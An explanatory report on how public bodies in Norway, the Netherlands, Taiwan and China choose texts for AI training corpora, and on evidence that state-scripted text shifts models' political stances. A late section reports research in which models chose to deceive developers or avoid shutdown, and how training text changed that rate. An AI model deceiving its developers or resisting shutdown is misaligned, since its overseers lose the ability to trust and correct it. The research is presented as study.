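# Who Should Choose What Goes into a Public AI Training Corpus

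## What a public training corpus is and what choosing its contents involves

A training corpus is the collection of texts from which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns. The corpus is public when a public body builds it, pays for it or directs the work. Norway, Taiwan, China and the Netherlands have such corpora. The Dutch economics ministry pays for GPT-NL, a project to train a Dutch model on text that its builders may lawfully use. The project is meant to reduce dependence on others. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that Dutch-speaking organisations otherwise rely on large multilingual models in which Dutch is secondary.

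The institution or board that decides what goes into a public corpus is the selecting body. Its selection rule is the written policy by which it admits works, excludes them or gives them more weight. The questions are whether a state that runs a corpus gains influence over the stances AI models take, and which safeguards have restrained governments that had similar power in the past.

### What a model learns from text

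A language model calculates what is most likely to come next after a given stretch of text, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, puts it. It starts out with billions of adjustable numbers and no knowledge. Developers then run text through it, compare its guess about the next piece with the piece that really follows, and adjust the numbers so that the real piece would have had a higher probability. Over a text of N pieces x₁ to x_N, training pushes this quantity down:

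loss = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. The sum has no term for truth or importance, and every piece counts once each time it appears. Suppose most accounts of street protests in a corpus come from police bulletins. Even without any instruction about protests, the model will tend to give "unlawful" a higher probability after the words "Sunday's demonstration was" than it would if the accounts came from the organisers.

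Tokens are the pieces into which software called a tokenizer cuts text, each a word or part of a word. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents an English corpus of three trillion tokens, distinguishes tokens from words because the token count depends on the tokenizer. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports counts from 248 to 311 billion tokens for the same collection of scanned books at Harvard, using five different models' tokenizers. To compare the sizes of two corpora, it helps to know which tokenizer produced each figure.

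Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose makers publish all their training data. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, and developing the base model took over 90 percent of the computing. National corpora are much smaller. The GPT-NL corpus contains 36 billion Dutch tokens, about 0.6 percent of the Olmo 3 maximum, and its builders added English, German, Danish and computer code to make up the volume. A small national corpus can also be used for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on additional text, often in one language.

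Post-training comes last. The developer gives the model examples of good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually rewards it for the better of several answers. This stage shapes how the model replies and what it refuses, and a public body can intervene in it without changing the corpus. For the Swiss public model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) set aside 72,698 prompts as ideologically controversial and had another language model judge candidate answers by a "Swiss AI Charter", whose eleven articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building.

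Model values are the measurable stances and priorities that a model shows in its answers. The term does not imply that the model has convictions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer a workable definition in *Value Drifts*. They asked a model 550 questions on eleven topics, including whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. A second model then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of those probabilities. How good this measure is depends on the questions, however. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own values shift moderately with the wording of the prompt, while their choices in decision tasks hardly change. *STONIC* (2026) distinguishes between what a model endorses in isolation, what it picks when two values conflict and what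 it writes freely, since these may differ.

### The steps of building a corpus

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) divides the life of a language dataset into ten stages, from creation to deletion, and argues that how each stage is managed affects which values the dataset can support. The work came out of BigScience, a year-long workshop of over a thousand people. For a body choosing what goes into a corpus, the ten stages reduce to seven steps, several of which look like engineering tasks.

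The first step is acquiring text. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents, and kept only the documents in English. The GPT-NL team mostly went to Dutch institutions instead, such as councils, courts, archives and the national library. Text is more likely to be included if its holder keeps it in good order and is willing to share it.

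Clearing rights strongly affects what a corpus contains. Van Oort and colleagues accept only works in the public domain or under the least restrictive licences. Wikipedia's licence requires reusers to share on the same terms, so the team excluded it and instead converted entries from Wikidata, a database of facts, into Dutch sentences. Their crawl found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens of web text with some sign of an open licence, but only 37 million words remained after strict licence checks.

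Government documents pass the rights check easily. Municipal council documents make up 14.1 billion of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, and official announcements, other government documents, court rulings and parliamentary papers bring the share to about 63 percent. This share is a result of copyright, not of any minister's request. The model also learns from some 25 billion Dutch tokens that stay private, under agreements with news publishers and other partners. Other corpora contain a smaller share of government text or favour a different kind of material. Legal and legislative text accounts for 24 percent of the openly licensed Brazilian corpus in *Manacá-1B* (2026). At Harvard, the rights check left 983,004 public-domain volumes, and about 60 percent of the collection they came from dates from between 1820 and 1920.

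Rights holders can also withdraw their text. The Apertus team checked which websites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites' text from all earlier years too, which removed roughly 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. Because only the text of publishers who object is removed, there is no reason to expect the loss to be even across kinds of writing.

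Excluding means taking out text that is lawful but unwanted, such as abuse or private data. Builders disagree about what to exclude. Soldaini and colleagues included 89 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit. Van Oort and colleagues left Reddit out as a likely source of discriminatory and offensive opinion, yet they kept old archives with a lot of harmful content because of what these contain about Dutch history. A filter's strictness can also depend on something unrelated to harm. Soldaini and colleagues compared two settings by ablation, training otherwise identical small models on differently treated text. The strict setting removed around 30 percent of the text and generally gave the better model, but they chose the lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent, because they needed the tokens. Apertus removes a fixed share, the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity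 scores in each of nine languages, regardless of how much abuse that language's web pages contain.

Filtering for quality usually means scoring documents by rules of thumb or by how closely they resemble examples someone has picked as good. Soldaini and colleagues use such filters and call the criteria "inherently ideological". In effect, these criteria are a selection rule that nobody has debated. Language filters can have the same effect by accident, since text in dialect may score as "less Dutch" and be removed. The GPT-NL team therefore reads samples near the cut-off and adjusts the threshold for each collection.

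Removing duplicates shrank the web text in *Olmo 3* from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents. A government press release that 200 news sites reprint counts as either one document or 200, depending on this step, and by the formula above that count determines how strongly the release influences the model. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the Olmo team kept the copy with the latest crawl date, so if an office had quietly amended a statement, the amended version would tend to survive. Leaving duplicates in is also a choice. Van Oort and colleagues did not compare their collections with one another, and they warn that the same council or government document may appear several times.

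Then comes weighting. A tranche is a part of the corpus that comes from one source or is of one kind, and its sampling weight is how often training uses it relative to its size. Dividing the tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used in pretraining by the tokens they had available gives these weights:

| Tranche | Available tokens | Tokens in training mix | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
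| Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A mathematical web page thus counted about eight times as much as an average page from the general web. The team chose its proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, fitting a formula that predicts test results from the mix, and searching for the mix with the best predicted average. The tests measured skills such as mathematics, code and question answering, and the winning mix gave heavy weight to science and software. When the team swapped in other tests, a different mix won. GPT-NL bases its weights partly on a risk rating, so it repeats collections less if reviewers consider them risky. Declining to weight sources doesn't avoid the problem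 either. *OPEN-1B* (2026) set each source's share by its file size on disk, so whoever produced the most text had the most influence on the mix.

The last step is release, which determines who can check the earlier steps. Van Oort and colleagues publish their corpus for any use and include each collection's risk rating, but they release only a description of the publishers' material. Harvard's release came with a noncommercial licence and a request for contact details. Even a full release allows only limited checking. Soldaini and colleagues concede that nobody can inspect all of *Dolma*. Reading its 4.4 billion documents at one second each would take about 138 years.

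### Two older institutions that select for the public

States have long paid for institutions that choose among works and opinions on the public's behalf, and two have records worth studying. One is the national library with legal deposit, which requires publishers to give the library a copy of what they publish. Francis I of France introduced such a requirement in 1537. In principle it covers a book that attacks the government as well as a cookery book, so admission doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

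The other is the public broadcaster at arm's length from government, where the state provides the money and legal mandate but people who don't answer to it decide on particular content. British ministers, for instance, settle the BBC's charter and licence fee, while the BBC's editors decide what goes on air. When such an arrangement fails, the result is capture, meaning that a formally independent public body serves those in power. (Economists more often use the word for a regulator that serves the industry it oversees.) Capture can happen without any change to the statute, so the law that establishes a body to select a corpus's contents is weak evidence of how that body behaves.

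Libraries and public broadcasters are a fair comparison because a body selecting works for a corpus would, like them, spend public money, handle works that criticise the government funding it, and face ministers with an interest in the outcome. The two institutions cover different steps. Libraries have experience with admitting works and with demands to remove them, while broadcasters have to divide limited airtime among opinions, which is close to setting sampling weights.

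The comparison with libraries and broadcasters is weakest on visibility. A reader can notice that a book is missing from a library's shelf, and a viewer can notice that the news has left out the opposition, but nobody can see a corpus in a model's answer. Fully open data, such as that of *Olmo 3*, is a partial exception because researchers can trace a model's output back to training text. That takes tools and some reason to look, and it isn't possible where the corpus is closed.

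A model also may not reproduce the balance of views in its training text, whereas a reader at a shelf with seven books on one side and three on the other finds that same balance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, mixed the groups' majority answers in eleven proportions and post-trained three models on the mixtures. On questions the training text had covered, the models' direct answers leaned further towards the larger side than the text did, though the effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The experiment tested post-training, and pretraining on ordinary prose could have different effects.

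A broadcaster's editors are also responsible for what goes on air, whereas a developer uses the corpus to build the model that produces the answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely determines the stances they measured, but they left open how much pretraining contributes. When a model gives a slanted answer, the body that selected the corpus can blame the developer, the developer can blame the corpus, and an outsider can't tell from the answer alone who is right.

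## Who chooses for the public corpora that exist now

Norway's national library chooses the texts for the country's public corpus, and a research institute does so in the Netherlands. Taiwan's corpus consists of what about 200 government agencies submit. China has several corpora, including one made by the Communist Party's newspaper. Most of these bodies had ties to government before anyone asked them for training data.

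### Norway's library and the newspaper publishers

On 19 December 2025 the National Library of Norway signed a contract with Kopinor, an organisation that licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers. The *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* has 24 sections and is probably the most detailed public document of its kind. Kopinor signed for 23 associations, including those of journalists, translators and comedy writers, but the contract covers only newspaper text. It excludes magazines, the specialist press, all pictures and books, although the library had been negotiating over literature at the same time.

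There is also a time limit, which the National Library of Norway (2026) reads as a rolling cut-off one year before a model's release. For a model released in August 2026, the licensed papers would end in August 2025, just before Norway's September 2025 election.

Under section 6, the library decides which publications are used to train which model. Publishers have no vote, and the contract doesn't set criteria for the choice or require the library to give reasons.

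Publishers can only remove texts from the corpus, not add them. Section 16 of the contract lets any affected rightsholder exclude its works before or after the contract takes effect. A later exclusion applies only to future training, so models the library has already released don't change. Rightsholders may also list single articles for removal for privacy, defamation, copyright or any other reason they consider relevant. They update the list every three months, and the library must delete everything on it. The library keeps a record of the deletions, which rightsholders may see on request. The contract doesn't require anyone to publish that record, so a newspaper could remove an article that had embarrassed it or a politician without any outsider learning of it.

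Once the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation, the licence extends to rightsholders who never joined Kopinor, so a small local paper is included unless it withdraws. Publishers who stay in also get a small benefit, an exemption from one restriction in the licence for the finished models.

Section 19 covers the case in which many publishers leave. The library made it a precondition that the texts remaining after withdrawals are representative in volume, language, genre and time period. If they stop being representative, the library may end the contract at once or renegotiate the terms, including the annual payment of 45 million kroner. This protects the library from paying for a depleted collection, but the public can't enforce it, and the contract doesn't define how to measure any of the four qualities. Political outlook isn't among them,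 so if a conservative daily withdrew and the library replaced it with a socialist daily of the same size, language and age, the corpus would still be as representative as before by the contract's criteria.

The library doesn't choose everything its models learn from, either. The contract allows it to start from a model that someone else has pretrained, and section 11 leaves that earlier pretraining outside the agreement. *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience* (Brygfjeld, 2025), a set of slides by an adviser at the library, gives Llama and Mistral, two families of commercial models, as examples. Whoever picked the text for those models probably chose more of the training text of a Norwegian model built on them than the library did, because a national corpus is much smaller than the collections used for pretraining.

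Under the contract, the library can't pass the corpus to third parties without an agreement with the rightsholders, though it may let Norwegian universities train research models on the material. Anyone else who wanted to check the corpus for slant would have to ask the publishers. Brygfjeld reports that 85 percent of the newspapers are digitised and 79 percent are available to all, but readers can't tell which ones the library used or how much weight each one got. Section 22, headed "Supervisory body", sets up only regular contact meetings between the two parties.

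Ministers have influence through the library's mandate and funding. Brygfjeld dates the government's mandates for the negotiations to late 2023 and early 2025, and lists new funding for 10 to 12 posts, which would make a team of about 20. Parliament sets the budget. According to the slides, the Ministry of Culture asked the library to find out what copyrighted text is worth in training, which it did in its Mímir experiments, and to propose a way to compensate the copyright owners. The assignment does not cover which newspapers to use.

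That is reassuring, but the protection is weak. Section 6 settles whether the library or the publishers decide, and a contract between them can't stop a ministry from instructing its own library. The National Library of Norway itself writes that "the Norwegian government entered into an agreement, through the National Library", which is how one would describe a government department. Any real barrier would have to come from the laws and customs that govern the library.

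This arrangement produced the Borealis models. The library launched new ones in August 2026, using computing supplied by the company Sigma2. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) describes a family that covers both written forms of Norwegian and includes models for transcription and for Sami. The library used the licensed newspaper text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Two ministers attended the launch, where the message was that the models are as much a matter of language policy as of technology. Sigma2's chief executive opened with the example of a ninth-grader who would soon ask a school chatbot for homework help. Pupils like that don't choose their model, so the case for an independent selector is stronger for them than for a company that can pick another supplier.

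Anyone may use the Borealis models commercially, but the licence isn't open source. It forbids using the models to deliberately recreate training material or to run a service that mainly replaces the newspapers. Both limits serve the publishers. The contract also forbids the library to train models in ways that go against the rightsholders' interests, and it has no equivalent clause for readers. One would expect such terms from a negotiation between only the publishers and the library.

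In 2024, before settling such terms, Singapore's government asked local writers whether they would let their work train a national language model. Many objected, largely because the request left payment and protection unclear. The law arguably already allowed the training, since Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis. Norway took longer. According to Brygfjeld, the two sides first agreed on principles, including which content the library could use, who could use it and how it would license the models, and only then began formal negotiations over money. The Singaporean writers' refusal also affects the balance of the corpus, because writers who distrust a government most are the most likely to refuse, and leaving out their work makes the corpus friendlier to that government.

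### The Dutch project team

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, works on GPT-NL for the economics ministry, together with SURF, which provides computing to universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. No librarian or board is in charge of selection, and the people who need the tokens also decide whether to accept them.

The team's written rule, as van Oort and colleagues describe it, is that a collection must be useful for the model's intended purpose, be free for both commercial and noncommercial use, and not contain a large amount of harmful or biased material. To apply the rule, the team first gathers what it can about the collection's origin, often by talking to the people who made it. It then tests its filters on a representative sample before processing the rest. The last step is a risk analysis, when the team can still reject the whole collection.

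The first two tests leave little room for political preference, because a licence is either permissive or not. The harm test leaves more, because the team judges case by case whether a collection might damage a model through harmful language, personal data or low quality, and no outsider reviews its reasoning. A critic who suspected political bias would want the published risk ratings to also cover the collections the team refused.

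Much of the selection happened before the team saw any of the text. The Open State Foundation, a non-profit, sourced six collections, including the municipal council documents, the official announcements and the national library's texts. Their token counts add up to about 19.4 billion, or 53 percent of the Dutch tokens in the public corpus. Text owners also had a say, because the team's targeted crawls took only material whose owners had explicitly allowed it. Owners who did not reply were left out, the reverse of the Norwegian default.

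GPT-NL is the easiest of the state-backed corpora to check because anyone can download its public part. The project releases only descriptions of the texts it licenses from news publishers and other partners. Those texts make up about 40 percent of the Dutch text before weighting. Van Oort and colleagues write that the public part has little recent information about the world, and that the licensed part makes up for this. So outsiders can't read the texts most likely to affect how the model describes current politics.

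### Taiwan's agencies and their own texts

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025. According to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*, agencies had by then uploaded over 2,000 datasets with 600 million tokens. Academia Sinica, the national academy, later added policy recommendations and popular science. MODA's latest count, given when it announced new texts in the Hakka language, is more than 1.5 billion tokens. That is about 4 percent of the Dutch text in GPT-NL's public corpus, though the two projects may count tokens differently.

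The agencies do most of the selecting. MODA's *Taiwan AI Training Corpus*, the ministry's description of the programme, asks for traditional Chinese text that is coherent, complete and fluent and that reflects Taiwan's culture. It sets no requirement about points of view and mentions no outside reviewer. An agency can presumably leave out a report that criticises its own work. Some of the text was not selected this way, because the ministry also adds written material that agencies had released over more than ten years under the government's open data policy, before anyone thought of training models with it.

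The Taipei Times reported that most of the data comes from the ministries of culture and education and covers subjects such as history, languages and tourism. Dictionaries are among the resources users search for most. The Hakka contribution, about 20 million tokens, consists mainly of official publications and includes poetry, teaching materials, question banks for language exams and speech transcripts.

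A corpus like this leaves out most of what citizens write to and about one another. It has no newspapers, commercially published novels, online arguments, or pamphlets by campaigners or opposition parties. A model that relied on it would learn about a disputed reform chiefly in the words of the ministry behind the reform, and would pick up an official's prose style. The corpus also has a limited range of tone, because government agencies rarely publish the jokes, complaints and gossip that people use chatbots for.

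Government text does not always express the government's opinion, however. The Dutch corpus contains even more government text in absolute terms, but much of it comes from councils and parliament, where opposition members also speak and file motions. Judging by the subjects the ministry names, Taiwan's corpus draws more on the executive's cultural and educational work. A selecting body could gauge how one-sided its government text is by measuring how much of it comes from people who were free to disagree with the minister.

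For now the effect on any finished model is probably small, because a developer would have to mix the 1.5 billion tokens with a great deal of other text, and a dictionary entry carries little political opinion. The ministry also knows about the gap. It planned to bring in local governments in the first half of 2026 and to begin forming private-sector partnerships in the second. It says its aim is a database that can "fully represent Taiwan's sovereignty". Some private contributors may hold unwelcome opinions about sovereignty, and how the ministry treats their text will show how it understands that phrase.

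Model developers apply for the corpus through a website, and about 20 organisations did so in the first weeks. They use it under a standard licence that the ministry wrote with help from the Intellectual Property Office, so that nobody has to negotiate over each text.

### China's party newspaper and its internet regulator

The *People's Daily* has been developing what it calls a mainstream values corpus since 2023. The corpus had more than 96 million selected texts and roughly 790,000 question-and-answer pairs in June 2026, according to the newspaper's own figures, cited in a profile of the newspaper by State Media Monitor, a project that tracks government control of media. The newspaper also reports that major Chinese model developers have deployed the corpus.

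The selector here does not claim to be independent. The *People's Daily* is an institution directly under the party's Central Committee, and the party appoints its president and its editor-in-chief, who used to run a provincial propaganda department. State Media Monitor found no independent board, no charter protecting the editors and no outside oversight. It classifies the paper as "captured" media, partly because it could not establish how much of the group's money is public. Strictly speaking, though, only a body that was once independent can be captured, and the paper has been the party's official organ since 1949.

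The question-and-answer pairs deserve more attention than their number suggests because developers use such pairs for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that largely determined the stances Bhatia and colleagues measured. The newspaper supplies both kinds of material, so it can influence what a model has read and how it replies. There is no public data on how much weight any developer gives to either kind.

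The newspaper's publicly listed online subsidiary, 人民网 (People.cn), advertises corpora for large models alongside its text and picture licences. According to State Media Monitor, the group also sells content moderation and risk control to platforms and government bodies. One supplier can therefore sell a developer both the approved text and the tools for checking whether a model's output is acceptable.

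The newspaper has brought other organisations into the work. 人民日报's *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (2026), its report on a media forum in Wuhan, describes a service that media organisations can use to prepare their archives for AI training. An alliance built around the mainstream values corpus runs the service. China Telecom's cloud provides the computing, the speech-technology company iFlytek contributes tools for cleaning and labelling text, and Peking University helps with standards. At the same forum, a sister company presented a machine that relies on the same corpus to help officials write and proofread documents. If agencies publish those documents and they are later collected for training, the party's phrasing will enter a corpus again, this time attributed to an ordinary government office.

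On 3 December 2026 People.cn launched another service, People's Sources. 人民网's *“人民信源”发布！构建智能时代信源新生态* (2026) presents it as a way to get authoritative information read by machines and accepted by models, as people increasingly get answers from AI. The announcement focuses on where those answers come from and whether anyone can verify them, which suggests that the newspaper wants to supply not only training text but also sources that models consult while answering. Rules that cover only training corpora wouldn't apply to those sources.

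A person reading an AI's answer usually can't see any of this, whereas a person who opens the *People's Daily* knows whose newspaper it is. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world’s AI knows* quotes Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist who studies the influence of state media on models: "What AI does is it disconnects the messenger from the message."

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, works through the Cyber Security Association of China, which issues a series of general Chinese corpora under the regulator's guidance. The fourth came out on 15 September 2026 with 120 gigabytes of text. *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026), a report by the technology site IT之家, lists the national internet emergency centre, the search company Baidu, iFlytek, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and others as partners. It mentions strict data processing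 but gives no selection rule, so it isn't clear whether the regulator approves individual sources or only the finished corpus.

The association's AI safety committee had earlier released a dataset of 50 billion tokens in 100 million items. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* judged it too small to train a capable large model by itself, but useful as part of a training mix and for aligning a model with official views. Users can download the corpora after they register and verify their identity.

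Chinese public corpora aren't all of this kind. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a corpus of scientific data from every major discipline, which its library had built with almost a hundred research institutes. Local governments are building corpora too, though *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), which studies their practice, finds that the whole field is still at an exploratory stage. The political risk depends a good deal on the subject matter, and a library choosing scientific papers in China may work much like one elsewhere.

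### American libraries without a ministry

In the United States, research libraries have taken the lead. Harvard isn't a public body, and its Institutional Books is public only in the sense that others may use it. Librarians in effect chose the contents as they bought books for the university over two centuries, and copyright rules determine which of those books are free to use today. No current government took part in either step. The drawback is that most of the collection dates from a time when most women could not vote.

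The Public Interest Corpus, a project to make library books available for AI training, has moved to HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries run jointly. Such a partnership is harder for one government to direct than a national library, because no minister appoints its staff. But many of its members are state universities, which also depend on public money.

### Who can block a text and who can look

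| Corpus | Who decides | Under what authority | Who can veto a text | Who can inspect the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, newspaper corpus | National Library | Government mandate and contract with Kopinor | Rightsholders | The library, and universities it allows to train on the text |
| Netherlands, GPT-NL | Project team led by TNO | Funding from the economics ministry | Rightsholders, and the team's risk analysis | Anyone for the public part, nobody outside for the licensed part |
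| Taiwan, Sovereign AI Training Corpus | Agencies, within the digital ministry's criteria | Ministry programme | The agency that holds the text | Users who apply |
| China, mainstream values corpus | *People's Daily* | Central Committee of the Communist Party | The party, through the editors it appoints | Developers who receive it |
| China, general Chinese corpus | Cyber Security Association and partners | Guidance from the internet regulator | Presumably the regulator | Users who register and verify their identity |
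| Harvard, Institutional Books | University library | The university's own | Rightsholders, through copyright | Users who give contact details, for noncommercial purposes |

The vetoes in Norway and the Netherlands belong to the owners of the text. They prevent a government from taking a hostile newspaper's articles without its consent, but they do not help a newspaper that wants to be in the corpus and is rejected by the selector. None of the published arrangements gives authors or publishers a right to be included, or even to learn why they were refused. A government that wanted to tilt a corpus would therefore find it easier to leave texts out than to force them in, and the omissions would be harder to notice.

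The openness of the data is also a poor test of independence. A foreign researcher with a verified account may find it easier to obtain the Chinese regulator's corpus than the Norwegian newspapers, because the regulator wants its text to spread while Norwegian publishers want to keep selling theirs. Access lets a researcher measure what a corpus contains, but finding out what the selector turned down would also require a list of rejected works and the reasons for each rejection.

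## How far the choice of texts can shift a model's values

A few million tokens can noticeably change how a model answers questions about a government if its training data contains little else about that government in the same language. On subjects that millions of other pages discuss, the same amount of text would probably change very little. Most of the direct evidence comes from China, where the state scripts some newspaper articles and researchers have found a way to trace them.

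### State-coordinated media in existing corpora

State-coordinated media is news that a government has scripted or selected for publication. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to follow it from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots. They combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Then they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

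About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the leader or institution. The share for pages about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Under the same kind of text matching, only a twelfth as many documents overlapped with Chinese Wikipedia.

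Most of the matching documents share passages with a scripted article rather than reprinting it, sometimes because officials and journalists use the same set phrases. Only 12 percent came from a known government or news site, so a selector who excluded every such site would still have kept most of this text.

Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. State outlets tend to give their articles away, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs or sue AI companies that take them. The Dutch corpus contains so much government text for a similar reason.

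Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested what their models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore very likely included such text. But a model can memorise a phrase without adopting its point of view, so this test can't show whether the text changed any answers.

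### What a few thousand passages did to one model

To test this, the team took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and very little Chinese in its original training. They continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics and from the same years, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX that showed no sign of state scripting. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. Each copy answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and another model judged whether its answer or the original model's portrayed China more favorably.

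After retraining on 6,400 passages from scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Each passage had at most 512 tokens, for a total of no more than 3.3 million. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After retraining on 64,000 scripted passages, the model answered no and said that China's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

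The most important limit on this result is that the ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, so some of the change came from reading Chinese text of any kind. On whether local elections are fair, the model trained on web pages dropped the original model's "to a certain extent" and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. The effect of the scripting is the gap between the scripted articles and the other two sets, which is smaller than the 80 percent suggests. But censorship also affects what people write on Chinese web pages, so this gap would underestimate the overall effect of state control.

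The figure is better treated as a demonstration than as an estimate for commercial models for other reasons too. It measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The Chinese text came last, just before the fine-tuning, and later text tends to influence models more. The team also trained only a small set of additional parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which takes less computation. When they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, the effect shrank. A repeat with Llama 3.1, a newer and smaller model, showed the same overall pattern.

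The change also appeared in other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, followed by Japanese and Korean, with some effect in English. This order matches how many tokens each language shares with the simplified Chinese of the training text. A body that selects text in one language may therefore affect answers in a neighbouring one, whose speakers have no say in the selection.

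### Commercial models and other countries

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide which language each came from, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

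When a language model judged the answers, the gap was larger for the more capable models. It rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the team has since repeated this comparison, the memorisation test and the country comparison below with newer ones.

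The difference also appeared with 952 questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users wanted the model to write something, often for school or work, and only 30 percent wanted an answer to a question. Many people may therefore encounter the model's slanted phrases in essays that others used it to write.

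These comparisons show that answers differ between languages, but not which answer is closer to the truth. People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to the state.

The last study covered 37 countries, including Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Models answered questions in English and in the national language about each country, its institutions and its leaders. In countries with little press freedom, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the regime than the English ones. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

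This is a correlation across 37 countries, and places with a controlled press also differ from Norway in wealth, in how much people write online and in how well models handle the language. The team tested whether some languages produce friendlier answers about everything by asking about the United States and China in all of them, and the pattern did not appear. Still, a proper comparison would need a commercial model trained without any state-influenced text, and nobody has seen one.

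### Adding text and leaving it out

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the texts about AI. Each test scenario offered two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on the unaltered corpus picked the misaligned option 45 percent of the time.

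The team then had other models write millions of documents in which AI systems face such situations and behave well. When these documents made up about 1 percent of the training text, the rate fell to 9 percent. The same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly raised the original rate only to 51 percent.

The added documents made up only one percent of the total, but about 2,800 of them covered situations similar to each test scenario. On a second set of scenarios with no matching documents, the good examples still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad examples made no difference.

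Timing mattered as well. Half a billion tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining, about 0.09 percent of the model's training data, worked almost as well as ten times as many spread over the whole run. After post-training, the rates were 15.2 and 13.2 percent. If developers use a public body's corpus for continued pretraining, its text therefore enters training at the most influential point.

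The models were small, and each version was trained only once. The test forced a choice between two options, which is very different from how an assistant behaves over an hour of work. How an AI should behave is also an unusual subject because few people write about it from experience. Stances on taxation or religion may be harder to shift because people have written about these subjects for centuries.

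Removing text had a smaller effect than adding it, even though much more was removed. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus without most of its text about AI. Their filter took out more than 9 percent of the pretraining data, compared with the 1 percent of text they had added, and misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 percent.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on knowledge rather than values. The team removed documents related to a dangerous scientific subject before pretraining, to keep models from learning about it. The resulting models lacked the knowledge, and restoring it took a good deal of further training. However, the models could use the missing text if someone supplied it in the prompt. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies, which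 a model can pick up almost anywhere. The 14-point drop in misaligned choices suggests that the division isn't quite so clean.

A selecting body would therefore need different safeguards against different abuses. A government that wanted a model to admire it would have to add a lot of friendly text about itself, which people could notice in a published corpus. To keep a model from knowing about a particular scandal, it might only have to leave out an audit report and the few articles about it. A chatbot that searches the web could still find them, but only if the user knew to ask about the scandal.

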